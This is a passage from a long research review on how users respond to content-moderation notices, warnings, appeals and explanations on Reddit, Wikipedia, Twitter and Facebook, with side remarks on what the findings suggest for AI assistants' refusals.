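The user in the second row has broken a rule again, yet scores almost nothing for resistance. Only people who lose about as many posts as they keep score high, so ordinary repeat violations barely raise the score, and "compliance" here mostly means that someone kept posting. In the last row, a newcomer with no earlier posts who posts even once more cannot score above 0.07 for self-censorship, because they had no earlier activity to reduce. Zhou and colleagues also don't explain how they handled users who never posted again. The logarithm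 of zero is undefined, and if they dropped these users, they left out the clearest cases of disengagement.

Bots did best on these measures. Their average self-censorship score was 0.072 lower than that of personal accounts and 0.085 lower than that of team accounts, and their average compliance score was 0.045 and 0.078 higher, respectively. The differences in resistance were negligible. Zhou and colleagues attribute the bots' results to an "impersonality advantage", in which people take a bot's message as the application of a rule and not as a judgement of them. They attribute the poor result for team accounts to "institutional depersonalization", in which users can't tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine and feel that an appeal would be hopeless.

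These explanations are hard to reconcile, since being impersonal helps in one case and hurts in the other. Zhou and colleagues had no data on how users felt, so both explanations are conjectures. The gap between team and personal accounts is also tiny, at 0.013 for self-censorship. Team accounts appeared in only 1,559 communities, against 7,964 for personal accounts, and a gap that small could easily come from the kind of community that uses team accounts.

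The bots' advantage is larger, but bots remove posts for different reasons. The table shows these reasons for each type of account, as a percentage of the removals Zhou and colleagues could classify.

| Reason for removal | Bots | Team accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account too new, unverified or low in karma | 62 | 19 | 17 |
| Formatting or structure | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| Outside the community's rules or scope | 9 | 30 | 28 |
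| Poor quality or missing source | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| Spam or scams | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.6 | 7 | 4 |

Karma is the running total of votes that a user's posts have received, and many communities bar people who have too little of it. These users have done nothing wrong but have to wait or post elsewhere first, and most will stop losing posts with time whatever the notice contains. A person who forgot a tag can fix the post in a minute. These two categories account for 82 per cent of the classified removals by bots but only about a third of those by humans.

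Severity itself matters. Average self-censorship was 0.081 after formatting removals and 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content. For a single user, those scores would correspond to falls in posting of about 15 and 46 per cent, respectively. Average compliance was lower after removals for harmful or illegal content, at 0.765 compared with 0.878 after formatting removals. However, the "harmful" category makes up only about 1 per cent of the data and includes both copyright complaints and sexual content involving minors.

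Even so, the mix of cases can't fully explain the lower self-censorship after bot removals. If only the type of violation mattered, even bots that handled only formatting and humans who handled only harmful content would differ by just 0.064, the difference between the averages for those two categories. The actual gap is wider. Zhou and colleagues also found that bots did better within every category, modestly for formatting and by more for harmful content.

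That leaves selection *within* each category. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), a study of how Reddit governs itself, says bots do routine work that a rule can capture, while humans judge intent, civility and relevance. Among harmful posts, a bot will catch one with a banned word, while a human will catch a veiled insult, whose author has more to argue about. Bots probably also remove more newcomers' posts in every category, and newcomers can hardly score as self-censoring. Human moderators may also be more selective about which removals they explain. In the 36,514 moderation records used in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), bots made slightly under half of the removals. If that is typical, humans must have left most of their removals unexplained for bots to have sent 86 per cent of the explanations.

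The logs support a weaker claim than the one Zhou and colleagues make. They give no sign that automation does harm, since bots did no worse than humans in any category. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found no advantage for human explanations either. But the logs don't show that automation makes people comply. These results are mildly encouraging for assistants, whose refusals are always automated, though they don't show that users would be as patient with a machine that judges their intentions, a task Reddit's communities mostly leave to humans.

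### Long notices and reasoned ones

Zhou and colleagues also examined the wording of the explanations. They used a program called LIWC to count words in categories such as causes, emotions and pronouns, then combined counts that tend to rise and fall together into 32 composite scores and tested which scores went with which behaviour. They describe the model as linear in one place and logistic in another, so the coefficients are a better guide to the direction and relative size of these associations than to the effect on any particular user.

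Users resisted more after longer, more elaborate notices (0.271) and less after notices with more causal reasoning (−0.226). These findings are compatible because a notice can give a reason in a few words. For example, a short notice could say, "We removed this because the title leaves out the year. Add it and post again." A much longer notice for the same removal could thank the user for contributing, reproduce all twelve of the community's rules, warn against messaging individual moderators and link to a page of frequently asked questions without ever saying why the post was removed. The composite measure of length also includes long sentences and words such as "not", so it partly measures how many prohibitions a notice contains.

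Zhou and colleagues call the result for length an "irony of effort". They think a long justification makes users believe they are in serious trouble, which provokes reactance. A simpler possibility is that the relevant rule gets lost among the others. Or long notices may retain careless posters who would otherwise have left, which would raise the rate of repeat removals. For account removals, longer notices and notices that addressed the user warmly and directly both went with slightly less self-censorship, though the warm, direct notices too went with more resistance (0.249).

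Selection affects comparisons of wording differently from comparisons of sender. A bot sends the same stock text to everyone who triggers the same filter, so it doesn't adapt its tone to the offender. Differences in wording are therefore largely differences between communities, and a community that writes long notices may also have more complicated rules, which are easier to break again.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the effect of each feature depended on the type of violation. With 32 features, three outcomes and five categories to compare with account removals, this required 480 tests. If none of the effects were real, about 24 would still pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. They therefore applied a correction that aims to keep false positives to about 5 per cent of the results that pass. After the correction, 33 results passed. Seventeen of these concern self-censorship,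 ten resistance and six compliance. Nine involve formatting, nine harmful content and one the quality of the post. The table gives six of the 33. A positive number means that more of the feature went with more of the outcome.

| Feature of the notice | Outcome | After account removals | After another type of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and elaboration | Resistance | 0.19 | 0.80 (poor quality) |
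| Logical connectives | Resistance | 0.34 | −0.22 (formatting) |
| Logical connectives | Compliance | −0.09 | 0.12 (formatting) |
| Warm, direct address | Resistance | 0.31 | 0.71 (rules or scope) |
| Numbers and references to the community | Resistance | 0.34 | 1.14 (harmful content) |
| Exclamation marks and prosocial words | Resistance | −0.32 | −1.05 (harmful content) |

The most useful result is that explanations with reasoning joined by logical connectives were associated with better behaviour when the user had a formatting mistake to correct, but with worse behaviour when the account was too new. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoned explanations work only where the violation has a clear remedy, which rule learning would also predict. Similarly, a reasoned refusal from an AI assistant may be more useful when the user can get an answer by leaving out one detail than when no rewording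 will help.

The detailed tables do not support some other claims in the main text. Zhou and colleagues report that length significantly increases resistance after harmful content, but that result is not significant after their own correction. They also describe harmful violations as "stoppable but not easily changeable", meaning that a notice can make these users stop posting but can't make them follow the rules. Their main evidence is that emphatic, negative language about what the user did increases self-censorship and has little effect on compliance. According to the tables, the effect on self-censorship does not survive correction, and the same language is associated with significantly less resistance and more compliance after harmful content. One regression is not enough reason to write sterner notices, but the data don't support giving up on these users either.

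### Evasion

None of these studies can distinguish users who comply from users who evade the filter or open a new account. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not link accounts belonging to the same person.

*Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* reports that moderators remove content from throwaway accounts, which people open for temporary use, more often than content from other accounts. But it compares types of account and doesn't follow users after a removal, so it can't show that people open throwaways to get around one. Throwaways may lose more content simply because they are new and have little karma, which is enough for many communities' bots to remove whatever they post.

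Better evidence comes from Instagram, which banned 17 tags that people used to promote eating disorders. Users invented variant spellings, which became more popular than the originals and carried more disturbing material, according to a study by Chancellor and others that Srinivasan and colleagues describe. Filters that match words are the easiest to evade this way, and many of Reddit's bots match words. Some of the extra compliance that Zhou and colleagues found among users moderated by bots may therefore come from people who learned which word to avoid.

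## Field experiments that changed the notice or the removal

Researchers running a field experiment can assign explanations at random, whereas in a log study moderators choose who gets one. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues, 2012) reports such an experiment on Wikipedia. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or *revert* someone else's edit, which restores the earlier text. Volunteers who patrol for vandalism use software that reverts an edit and leaves a stock warning for its author. For about two weeks in 2011, the researchers randomly assigned each author one of three warnings.

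The default warning was impersonal. A typical one told the author that an edit "has been reverted, as it appears to be unconstructive". It then told them to practise in the Sandbox, a page for test edits, to summarise their edits and to read an introduction to editing. In the second version, a volunteer gave their username, said in the first person that they had reverted the edit and invited questions, then added the same instructions. The third version had the personal opening but no instructions.

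A removal can change what users do next through the loss of their content (*removal*), their learning of the loss (*notification*), and how the message is worded (*wording*). Studies often measure their combined effect. In the Wikipedia experiment, however, everyone had lost an edit and received a warning, so any difference between the groups came from the wording.

### Three warnings on Wikipedia

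The researchers sent warnings to 4,512 people and analyzed only the 2,451 who opened them within a month. This doesn't bias the comparison, because people couldn't see which version they had until they opened it. But nearly half the recipients didn't read their notice in that month, a problem that can't be seen in public logs.

The table shows how each personal warning compared with the default over the 72 hours after the user read it. The first two rows are counts of contacts and edits per person. The last two are in log odds, where zero means no difference. Bold marks statistically significant results. The figures for registered users are for people who had received messages before, while those for unregistered users are for people receiving their first message. The unregistered figures are sums of the published coefficients, so they have no significance tests of their own. Both assume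 the person had made no edits in the previous 72 hours.

| Outcome | Registered: personal, with instructions | Registered: personal, no instructions | Unregistered: personal, with instructions | Unregistered: personal, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted the sender | 0.05 | **0.28** | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Edits to articles | **−1.05** | 0.45 | −0.43 | −0.16 |
| Kept editing (log odds) | **−0.83** | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
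| Received another warning (log odds) | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Among these registered users, the personal warning without instructions led to about 28 more contacts with the sender per 100 people. The personal warning with instructions reduced later editing by about one edit per person and cut the odds of continuing to edit by more than half. The drop in editing applied only to people who had been inactive. It shrank by 0.30 edits for each recent edit a person had made, so people with four or more recent edits went on to edit more after this warning than after the default.

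These effects largely disappear for unregistered users, who made up most of the experiment. The tables support the claim that registered users are more likely to reply to a personal message that asks nothing of them. The abstract makes a broader claim, describing the personal messages as "much more successful across a variety of outcome metrics" than the default.

No version measurably changed how many people received another warning. Geiger and colleagues had feared that friendlier messages would deter people less, and found no sign of it. But the experiment was too small to rule out an effect in either direction. For the personal message without instructions, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 40 per cent lower odds of another warning to two and a half times the odds.

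The design also makes it hard to say which part of the wording mattered. There was no impersonal warning without instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of instructions. The version without instructions also contained an extra line, "Wikipedia is written by people like you and me", which may have affected the result. The poor result for the longer personal message fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that longer notices were associated with more repeat removals, but the messages here differed in more than length.

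The instruction to use the Sandbox clearly failed. Only 16 of 2,445 people went on to edit it, including about 1 per cent of those who received the default warning. A notice or refusal can include a next step that almost nobody takes, and checking only that the step is there would not reveal this.

### Changing what the remover sees, and adding a conversation

One of these researchers had already tried to improve such exchanges through the editors who do the reverting. *NICE* (Halfaker, Song and colleagues, 2011) tested two additions to the screen that editors saw when they were about to revert someone. One alerted them if the other person had made fewer than 100 edits, and the other was a box for writing to that person without leaving the page. Some editors got one addition, some got both, and a control group got neither. The analysis covers 487 people whose work these editors reverted.

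Newcomers whose reverting editor had seen the alert were 20 percentage points less likely than newcomers in the control group to cut back substantially on editing articles. With the message box alone, newcomers were 33 points more likely to show a substantial decline in quality, which the researchers measured by how often other people reverted their later edits. Experienced editors' quality improved under all three arrangements, but those whose reverters had both the alert and the message box were less likely to increase their activity.

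These results are fragile because the groups were small and the researchers made many comparisons. Only 26 reverting editors used the additions enough to count, which left 22 newcomers in the group with the box alone and 34 in the group with the alert alone. The alert may also have changed which newcomers the editors chose to revert, in which case the groups would have differed from the start. Halfaker and colleagues don't report how often anyone used the box or what they wrote, so the experiment can't show that better messages caused the improvements.

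Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a much more ambitious addition in *Taming toxic talk*. They worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities and invited people to talk to an AI chatbot if moderators had removed one of their comments and Perspective, a Google program that scores text for rudeness, had rated it toxic. About 12 per cent of those invited, 893 people, agreed. The researchers randomly assigned 340 of them to a control group, which had no conversation, and the other 553 to one of five chatbots.

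The first three chatbots opened by quoting the removed comment and asking why the person had written it. One then told stories about the harm toxic comments do, another appealed to community norms, and the third had no particular style. Many users found these chatbots condescending, so the researchers wrote two gentler versions. One opened by asking what makes an online conversation productive, and the other asked whether the person had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

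With the gentler approach, 34 per cent of conversations showed signs of self-reflection and 11 per cent showed hostility, compared with 12 and 29 per cent for the confrontational chatbots. But fewer people agreed to take part. About 9 per cent accepted the general invitation, compared with 20 per cent for the one that mentioned the removed comment. Some participants asked for advice, and a few described loneliness or a difficult upbringing. One called the exchange "cathartic" and promised to spread less toxicity.

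None of this measurably changed behaviour. Over the next four weeks, the people who had talked to a chatbot didn't differ significantly from the control group in how toxic their comments were, how much they posted or whether moderators removed another comment. In the control group, roughly 70 per cent had another comment removed in the first round and 60 per cent in the second. For the gentler chatbots, the confidence interval for the share of users with another removal runs from 8 percentage points below the control group to 8.5 points above it. A dramatic improvement is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a five-point improvement, which a large platform would still value.

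Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who reflected most may rarely have been toxic. Participants with a more toxic record did have more hostile conversations. Participants may also have been sincere but unable to change, since many said they already knew their behaviour was wrong. In that case, teaching them the rules would add little. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and a stronger model might do better. But these models already conducted the conversations well, so more fluent replies may not help.

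Someone who read only the transcripts would have thought the gentler chatbots had succeeded. Similarly, a user's gracious reply to an assistant's refusal is weak evidence of what that user will try next.

### A warning without a removal

For *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021) warned Twitter users whose posts were still up. In the summer of 2020 they identified 27 accounts that Twitter had just suspended, apparently for hateful language. They selected 4,327 followers of these accounts who had used a word from a list of hateful terms in at least 3 per cent of their recent tweets, and randomly assigned each one to receive one of six public warnings or none. In each warning they mentioned the suspended account and told the follower that hateful language could get them suspended too.

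Before the experiment, about 7 per cent of the followers' tweets contained a hateful term. In the week after a warning, that share fell by 0.7 percentage points compared with followers who received no warning, a reduction of about 10 per cent. The effect had faded after a month. Nobody in either group lost a post, so the experiment isolates the effect of notification, although the message threatened a future loss instead of explaining one that had already happened.

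The six versions formed three pairs, which varied how legitimate the warning seemed, how credible it was, and how much the user stood to lose from a suspension. The largest fall in hate speech, 15 to 20 per cent, came from a message that began by granting that "you have every right to express yourself", according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). Procedural justice would predict this, as would reactance theory, because the message acknowledges the freedom it threatens. Press coverage, such as Popular Science's *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*, focused on the result.

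But the differences between the six messages were small enough that they could be due to chance, and none of the predictions that the stronger version in each pair would work better was supported. The experiment is much stronger evidence for warning people than for any particular wording.

The messages about what users would lose if suspended had the weakest effects, which fits poorly with deterrence theory. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than by frightening them. The warnings came from unknown accounts with about 100 followers, so an official warning could have a larger effect or provoke more anger. Popular Science reports more than 200 reactions to the warnings, some of them angry, but on average the warned users did not become more hateful. One suspended account supplied 1,889 of the 4,327 followers,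 so the results depend heavily on a single audience. Because the researchers counted words from a list, a user who switched to a coded insult would appear to have improved.

### Facebook's deletion threshold

Platforms are reluctant to leave harmful posts up for the sake of an experiment. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) avoided this problem. Facebook uses a program called a classifier to score how likely each comment is to break a rule, in this case the one against violence and incitement. Above a certain score, Facebook hides the comment, so people see it only if they choose to view all comments. Above a higher score, it deletes the comment and warns the author. If the author has recently broken other rules or the same one, it also suspends them for a day.

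Comments just below and just above the deletion threshold are almost equally bad, so comparing their authors comes close to a random experiment. However, the score doesn't decide every case. Facebook removes some comments below the threshold after users report them, and other systems spare some above it. To correct for this, the researchers divided the difference in later violations by the difference in the chance of deletion:

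effect of deletion = (later violations just above − later violations just below) ÷ (share deleted just above − share deleted just below)

Suppose Facebook deletes 60 per cent of comments just above the threshold and 20 per cent of those just below it. If commenters just above it average 0.20 later violations and those just below it average 0.25, the estimated effect of deletion is (0.20 − 0.25) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20), or −0.125 violations per commenter. This method, called a *fuzzy regression discontinuity*, measures the effect only for borderline comments, not for clear violations such as explicit threats.

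The data covered 412 million comments that American adults made in the summer of 2022. First-time offenders just below the threshold made about 13 comments each in the following week, of which Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23. Deletion reduced the number of comments by 4.6, or about a third, and the number of violations by 0.12, or about half. Violations per 100 comments fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.8 to 1.3, so much of the first week's improvement came from people posting less.

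Over four weeks, the reduction in violations grew to 0.19 per person, and the difference in activity was no longer statistically significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion discouraged rule-breaking without permanently discouraging participation. That may be right, but the activity estimate was very imprecise by then, with a confidence interval from about ten fewer comments to six more. Repeat offenders showed a similar reduction in violations, of 0.28 over four weeks, even though the researchers excluded the day of their suspension.

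Facebook warned people when it deleted their comments, so removal and notification came together. Two results suggest that notification accounted for much of deletion's effect. First, hiding a comment had no significant effect on the commenter's later violations or activity, in a sample of more than 700,000 first-time offenders. Second, comments just below the deletion threshold had usually already scored high enough for Facebook to hide them. Commenters on both sides of the threshold had therefore lost much of their audience, and a large part of the remaining difference was that one group received a warning. However, hiding and deletion apply to comments of different severity, and deletion is a heavier penalty.

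The researchers also looked at other people in the same discussion, who received no warning and saw no sign that a comment had disappeared. In discussions with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion reduced later violations by 0.95, or by 0.88 excluding the original author's comments. The researchers found no significant effect in longer discussions. Because these bystanders weren't warned, this is the closest any of the experiments comes to isolating the effect of removal, but the author's own silence after the warning may also have calmed the discussion.

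The following table sets out what each of these comparisons can show.

| Comparison | What differed between the groups | Effect isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia warnings (Geiger and colleagues) | Tone and instructions | Wording |
| Reverting screen (Halfaker and colleagues) | What the reverting editor saw | None clearly |
| Chatbots on Reddit (Foote and colleagues) | A conversation after the removal | An added conversation |
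| Twitter warnings (Yildirim and colleagues) | A warning or silence | Notification |
| Facebook deletion, later conduct of the author (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Deletion and a warning | Removal and notification together |
| Facebook deletion, later conduct of others (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Whether the comment disappeared | Removal, nearly |

None of these experiments removed posts from two random groups and notified only one, or notified both and explained the reason to only one. Those designs would directly test whether notices and explanations help after a removal. Without them, the evidence for explanations still comes mainly from surveys and logs. The experiments give reasonable support for notifying people, but little for any particular wording.

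### Guidance before posting

A platform can also step in before anyone has broken a rule. Matias tested this in r/science by pinning a short comment with the community's rules to the top of some discussions. According to *The Language of Approval* (2025), the share of first-time commenters who followed the rules rose by about 8 percentage points, and participation by newcomers rose by about 70 per cent. Stating rules up front therefore doesn't necessarily deter people. An assistant could state its limits before a user runs into them. However, newcomers who read a pinned comment also learn that moderators will restrain everyone else, a benefit that a private conversation can't offer.

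*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes an experiment on 219,052 Twitter users, conducted by researchers who all worked for Twitter at the time. When users in the treatment group were about to post a reply that an algorithm classified as offensive, Twitter showed them the text and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could edit the reply, delete it or post it as written. Users in the control group saw no prompt.

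Over six weeks, prompted users sent 6.4 per cent fewer offensive replies, or 5.80 each compared with 6.20. Their total number of replies didn't change significantly. They posted 69 per cent of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9 per cent and revised 22 per cent. Of the 100 revisions the researchers examined, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were equally offensive and 3 were worse. In 18 cases the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The researchers counted offensive replies with the same algorithm that triggered the prompt, so if the algorithm missed a disguised swear word, they would have counted the revision as an improvement.

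The prompt also seems to have affected users' later messages. In the treatment group, 12.9 per cent fewer people wrote a fifth offensive reply. (The paper's discussion gives 20 per cent, which doesn't match its table.) People who repeatedly wrote offensive replies were about as likely as others to cancel or revise the first time they saw the prompt. But the more often people saw it, the more often they posted their replies unchanged. An assistant's standard refusal paragraph could likewise lose its effect on users who see it often.

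*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a Reddit feature that checks a draft against the community's rules while the user is writing. In r/AskReddit, for instance, every title must end with a question mark. If one doesn't, the feature displays a message and can block the post until the user fixes it. The researchers randomly switched the feature on for half of 97,616 users in 33 communities and followed each user for 28 days.

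| Outcome | Without guidance | With guidance | Change per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 | −13.0% |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 | +5.8% |

People with guidance submitted nearly 7,000 fewer posts than the control group, but about 1,260 more of their posts stayed up. The confidence interval for that increase runs from 0.6 to 11.2 per cent, so the true benefit could be slight. The evidence is much clearer that removals by Reddit's AutoModerator fell, by 35 per cent. Posts by people with guidance also received 29 per cent more comments and 36 per cent more upvotes, although they may have drawn some of that attention away from the control group's posts in the same communities.

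The effects were about the same for people who had visited the community in the previous 90 days and for those who hadn't, although newcomers should benefit most if guidance works by teaching the rules. This may be because regular visitors don't know the formatting rules either, or because the feature catches the mistake every time, so people don't need to learn them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had hoped that guidance would also make people more active in the community overall, but it didn't.

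Human moderators removed about as many posts as before. But among people who submitted at least one post, those with guidance had 17.7 per cent more posts removed by moderators. The researchers suspect that some users saw which rule had blocked them and changed the post just enough to get through. A user acting in good faith might also add a missing question mark, as asked, and then lose the post because the question breaks another rule that only a human would notice. This comparison is also no longer fully random, because guidance had already led some people to give up before submitting.

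This is the intervention in these experiments that most resembles an assistant's refusal. The user learns at once that the draft can't go through, often learns why, and can change it and try again. If an assistant named the detail that led it to refuse and then accepted a reworded request, the user might likewise have either fixed the problem or disguised it.

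## Laboratory experiments on wording, decider and appeal

Laboratory experiments, most of them online, let researchers vary a notice's wording, its apparent sender and the appeal route one at a time, which few field experiments have done. Most use *vignettes*, in which participants read about an invented removal, usually of someone else's post, and rate how fair it seems.

### A reason, a link or neither

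In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a profane or hateful post, and then told them that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either an employee called John, Joost or Pedro, or an algorithm called ModerHate. All participants learned that the post had broken the platform's guidelines. Some got no further detail, some got a link to the guidelines, and others got the specific reason, profanity or hate speech.

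Participants then gave ratings on seven-point scales. The table shows how the link and the specific reason changed these ratings, compared with no further detail, when the post was profane. Bold marks statistically significant results. The figures for the human moderator are sums of published coefficients, so they have no significance tests of their own. For example, the link changed outcome fairness by -0.28 points when the moderator was an algorithm. The model adds 0.29 for a human moderator, so the table gives 0.01.

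| Rating | Link, from algorithm | Link, from human | Specific reason, from algorithm | Specific reason, from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | **−0.28** | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| Fairness of the process | −0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Legitimacy | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Transparency | 0.04 | 0.32 | **0.41** | 0.74 |
| Trust | **−0.26** | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.16 |

A specific reason made moderation seem more transparent but not significantly fairer. Linking to the guidelines scored worse than giving no detail on outcome fairness and trust, but almost entirely when the link came from the algorithm. The abstract reports this effect for links in general, which is broader than the table supports. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people expect something personalised from algorithms and are disappointed by a link to general guidelines. If they are right, people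 would like an AI assistant's refusal less if it linked to the usage policy.

The specific reason scored higher than the link in all ten comparisons in the table, by between 0.12 and 0.42 points. The differences were smaller for hateful posts but in the same direction. Gonçalves and colleagues tested each message against one that gave no detail but didn't test the two against each other, so the individual differences are uncertain. But the pattern matches YouTube creators' complaints about stock replies.

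None of these effects is large. The 0.28-point drop in outcome fairness is about a sixth of a standard deviation. By comparison, participants rated the removal of the hateful post 0.92 points fairer than the removal of the profane one, and Portuguese participants gave ratings 0.67 points higher than Americans did. Participants probably cared more about whether they agreed with the rule than about how the moderator explained it.

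This experiment found no fairness benefit from explanations, whereas Jhaver and colleagues' Reddit survey did. Because everyone in the experiment knew about the removal, the difference strengthens the suspicion that part of the survey result came from notification. Participants may also have learned nothing from the explanation, since they had just read the post and could see for themselves that it was profane or hateful. If explanations help by teaching people the rules, little benefit would be expected here.

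Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, gave 325 people scenarios about other automated decisions, such as one about a loan, with explanations in different styles. Here too, the style generally made no significant difference to how just people thought the decision was. The main exception was that people reacted worse to case-based explanations, which point to a similar past case, than to sensitivity-based ones, which identify what would have had to be different to change the outcome. In a refusal, the equivalent of a sensitivity-based explanation would be to tell the user which detail to leave out.

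### Human and automated deciders

Gonçalves and colleagues found no significant difference between the algorithm and the human in perceived legitimacy, trust or either kind of fairness. They had expected people to rate the algorithm lower on legitimacy, trust and transparency. Participants who got no further detail rated the algorithm as more transparent than the human, at 4.90 against 4.66. Those who got a specific reason rated the two about the same, at 5.26 for the algorithm and 5.33 for the human.

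Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, also found that people trusted AI as much as humans. They told 676 participants that an AI, a human or both together had classified a post containing either hate speech or suicidal thoughts, and whether the post had been flagged. Some participants got no information about how the system worked, some got an explanation, and some got an explanation they could respond to. In the last version, described in Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, people saw a list of words the AI used to classify posts and could add their own. Being able to add words raised trust by giving people a greater sense of agency.

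The finding of equal trust is weaker than it sounds. Each decider's group had about 225 participants, and a comparison between groups of that size could easily miss a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The average also combines participants who thought of machines as accurate and objective, and trusted the AI more, with those who thought machines could not judge nuance, and trusted it less. A second article from Penn State reports that conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation, which Sundar and Molina suggest may come from distrust of the media and of social media companies.

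In a more realistic experiment, people did trust an AI's moderation decision less than one made by other users, and thought the system less accountable, mainly when the moderated comment was ambiguous. Their ratings of fairness did not differ. For this study, *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) had participants use a simulated social network for two days. Nearly 400 people took part, believing they were testing a new platform, according to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*. Each saw a harassing comment that one bot, posing as a user, had addressed to another. Participants learned that other users or an AI had moderated the comment, or did not learn who had.

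The ambiguity may explain why Gonçalves and colleagues found no such distrust. They chose posts that were plainly profane or hateful, so the algorithm was always right. People seem to accept a machine's decision when the case is obvious but doubt it when the case takes judgement. Deciding how to respond to the nurse's question about paracetamol takes judgement, because someone in danger could use the same words. Users have most reason to doubt that the system understood them when it refuses such requests.

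Earlier research is similarly divided. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites several studies in which users preferred human moderators, partly because they thought humans were better at recognising emotions. In other studies it cites, the type of moderator made no difference to perceived fairness, transparency or trust. It also cites evidence that people would rather appeal to a human, whom they expect to show more empathy.

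### Offering an appeal

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online experiment on automated moderation. None of the appeals improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy people found the decision, or how much control they felt they had. Procedural justice and reactance theory both predict, by contrast, that offering an appeal should help.

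This casts some doubt on SMGI's advice that a text box gives users a voice worth having whatever the outcome. Indifference to control can't be the explanation, because Vaccaro (2020) also found in her dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, that settings for adjusting a social media feed made users more satisfied, even when the settings did nothing. Perhaps appeals work differently because people encounter them only after the system has decided against them, whereas settings are available before anything has gone wrong.

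The appeals that people wrote suggest another reason. Besides the decision, they objected to the purpose of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system. Winning an appeal would not fix any of these. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Facebook, which required people to use their real names. Facebook's software repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill. After Facebook suspended Lance Brown Eyes, he got his name back, but it kept suspending others until the community went to the press.

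Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues distinguish an appeal, which comes after the decision and often goes through a separate channel, from *contestability*, which lets users influence a decision as the system makes it. They held nine workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had often harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. Participants wanted people like themselves represented in decisions, better communication and more compassion. These proposals come from a small number of people, and the workshops did not test whether they would make moderation seem fairer. But Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues cite a study of an algorithm for dividing goods between people, in which a contestable design improved perceived fairness because it let people discover the limits on what any decision could achieve. A good excuse may also improve perceived fairness by showing people such limits.

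A user who objects to an assistant's refusal in the next message and gets a new answer is closer to contesting a decision than to filing an appeal. The disappointing result for appeals may therefore not apply to a refusal that invites the user to clarify their purpose. Appeals can still correct mistakes, which is a good reason to offer them even where no law requires it and whether or not they make users feel better.

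### Explanations that language models write

All these experiments used fixed messages, whereas an assistant usually writes a new explanation each time. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) comes closer to this by having three language models explain the removal of particular posts. People rated 45 of these explanations for each of five countries on fluency, helpfulness and overall preference. Most raters preferred Aya-23, an open multilingual model, to GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1. The study compared the models only with one another, so it can't show whether writing an explanation for each post is better than using a stock notice. The raters also had no stake in the posts, and all three models are now several generations old.

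A system that writes each explanation afresh, instead of sending a stock message, may give different explanations to users in the same position. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that rejects two equally qualified applicants whose names suggest a different race and gender. One applicant learns that they need more leadership experience and is invited to reapply once they have it, while the other learns only that they do not meet the requirements. An audit of the decisions alone would miss this difference. Researchers could check refusals for the same problem by sending an assistant identical requests from users who describe themselves differently, then comparing how often it refuses and what reasons and alternatives it gives.

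### Where judgements and behaviour disagree

Participants in Ozanne and colleagues' study trusted an AI's decisions less than other users' decisions, but Zhou and colleagues found that on Reddit, notices from bots were associated with the highest compliance and the least self-censorship. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Reddit's bots mostly enforce rules that leave little room for judgement, while participants doubted the AI in ambiguous cases. People can also comply with a system they distrust. Someone who thinks a bot is stupid may still add the missing tag because that is quicker than arguing.

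How people rate guidelines also differs from how they act after receiving them. In the vignettes, a link to the guidelines made an algorithm's decision seem less fair. But in Shan and Qiu's Reddit data, according to the University of Florida, users improved more after removals when they received explanations or guidelines. Guidelines are useful to a person who wants to post again, but a bystander rating someone else's removal has no use for them. Even if selection explains part of the Reddit result, the vignette result is a better reason to quote the relevant rule in a notice than to leave the rules out.

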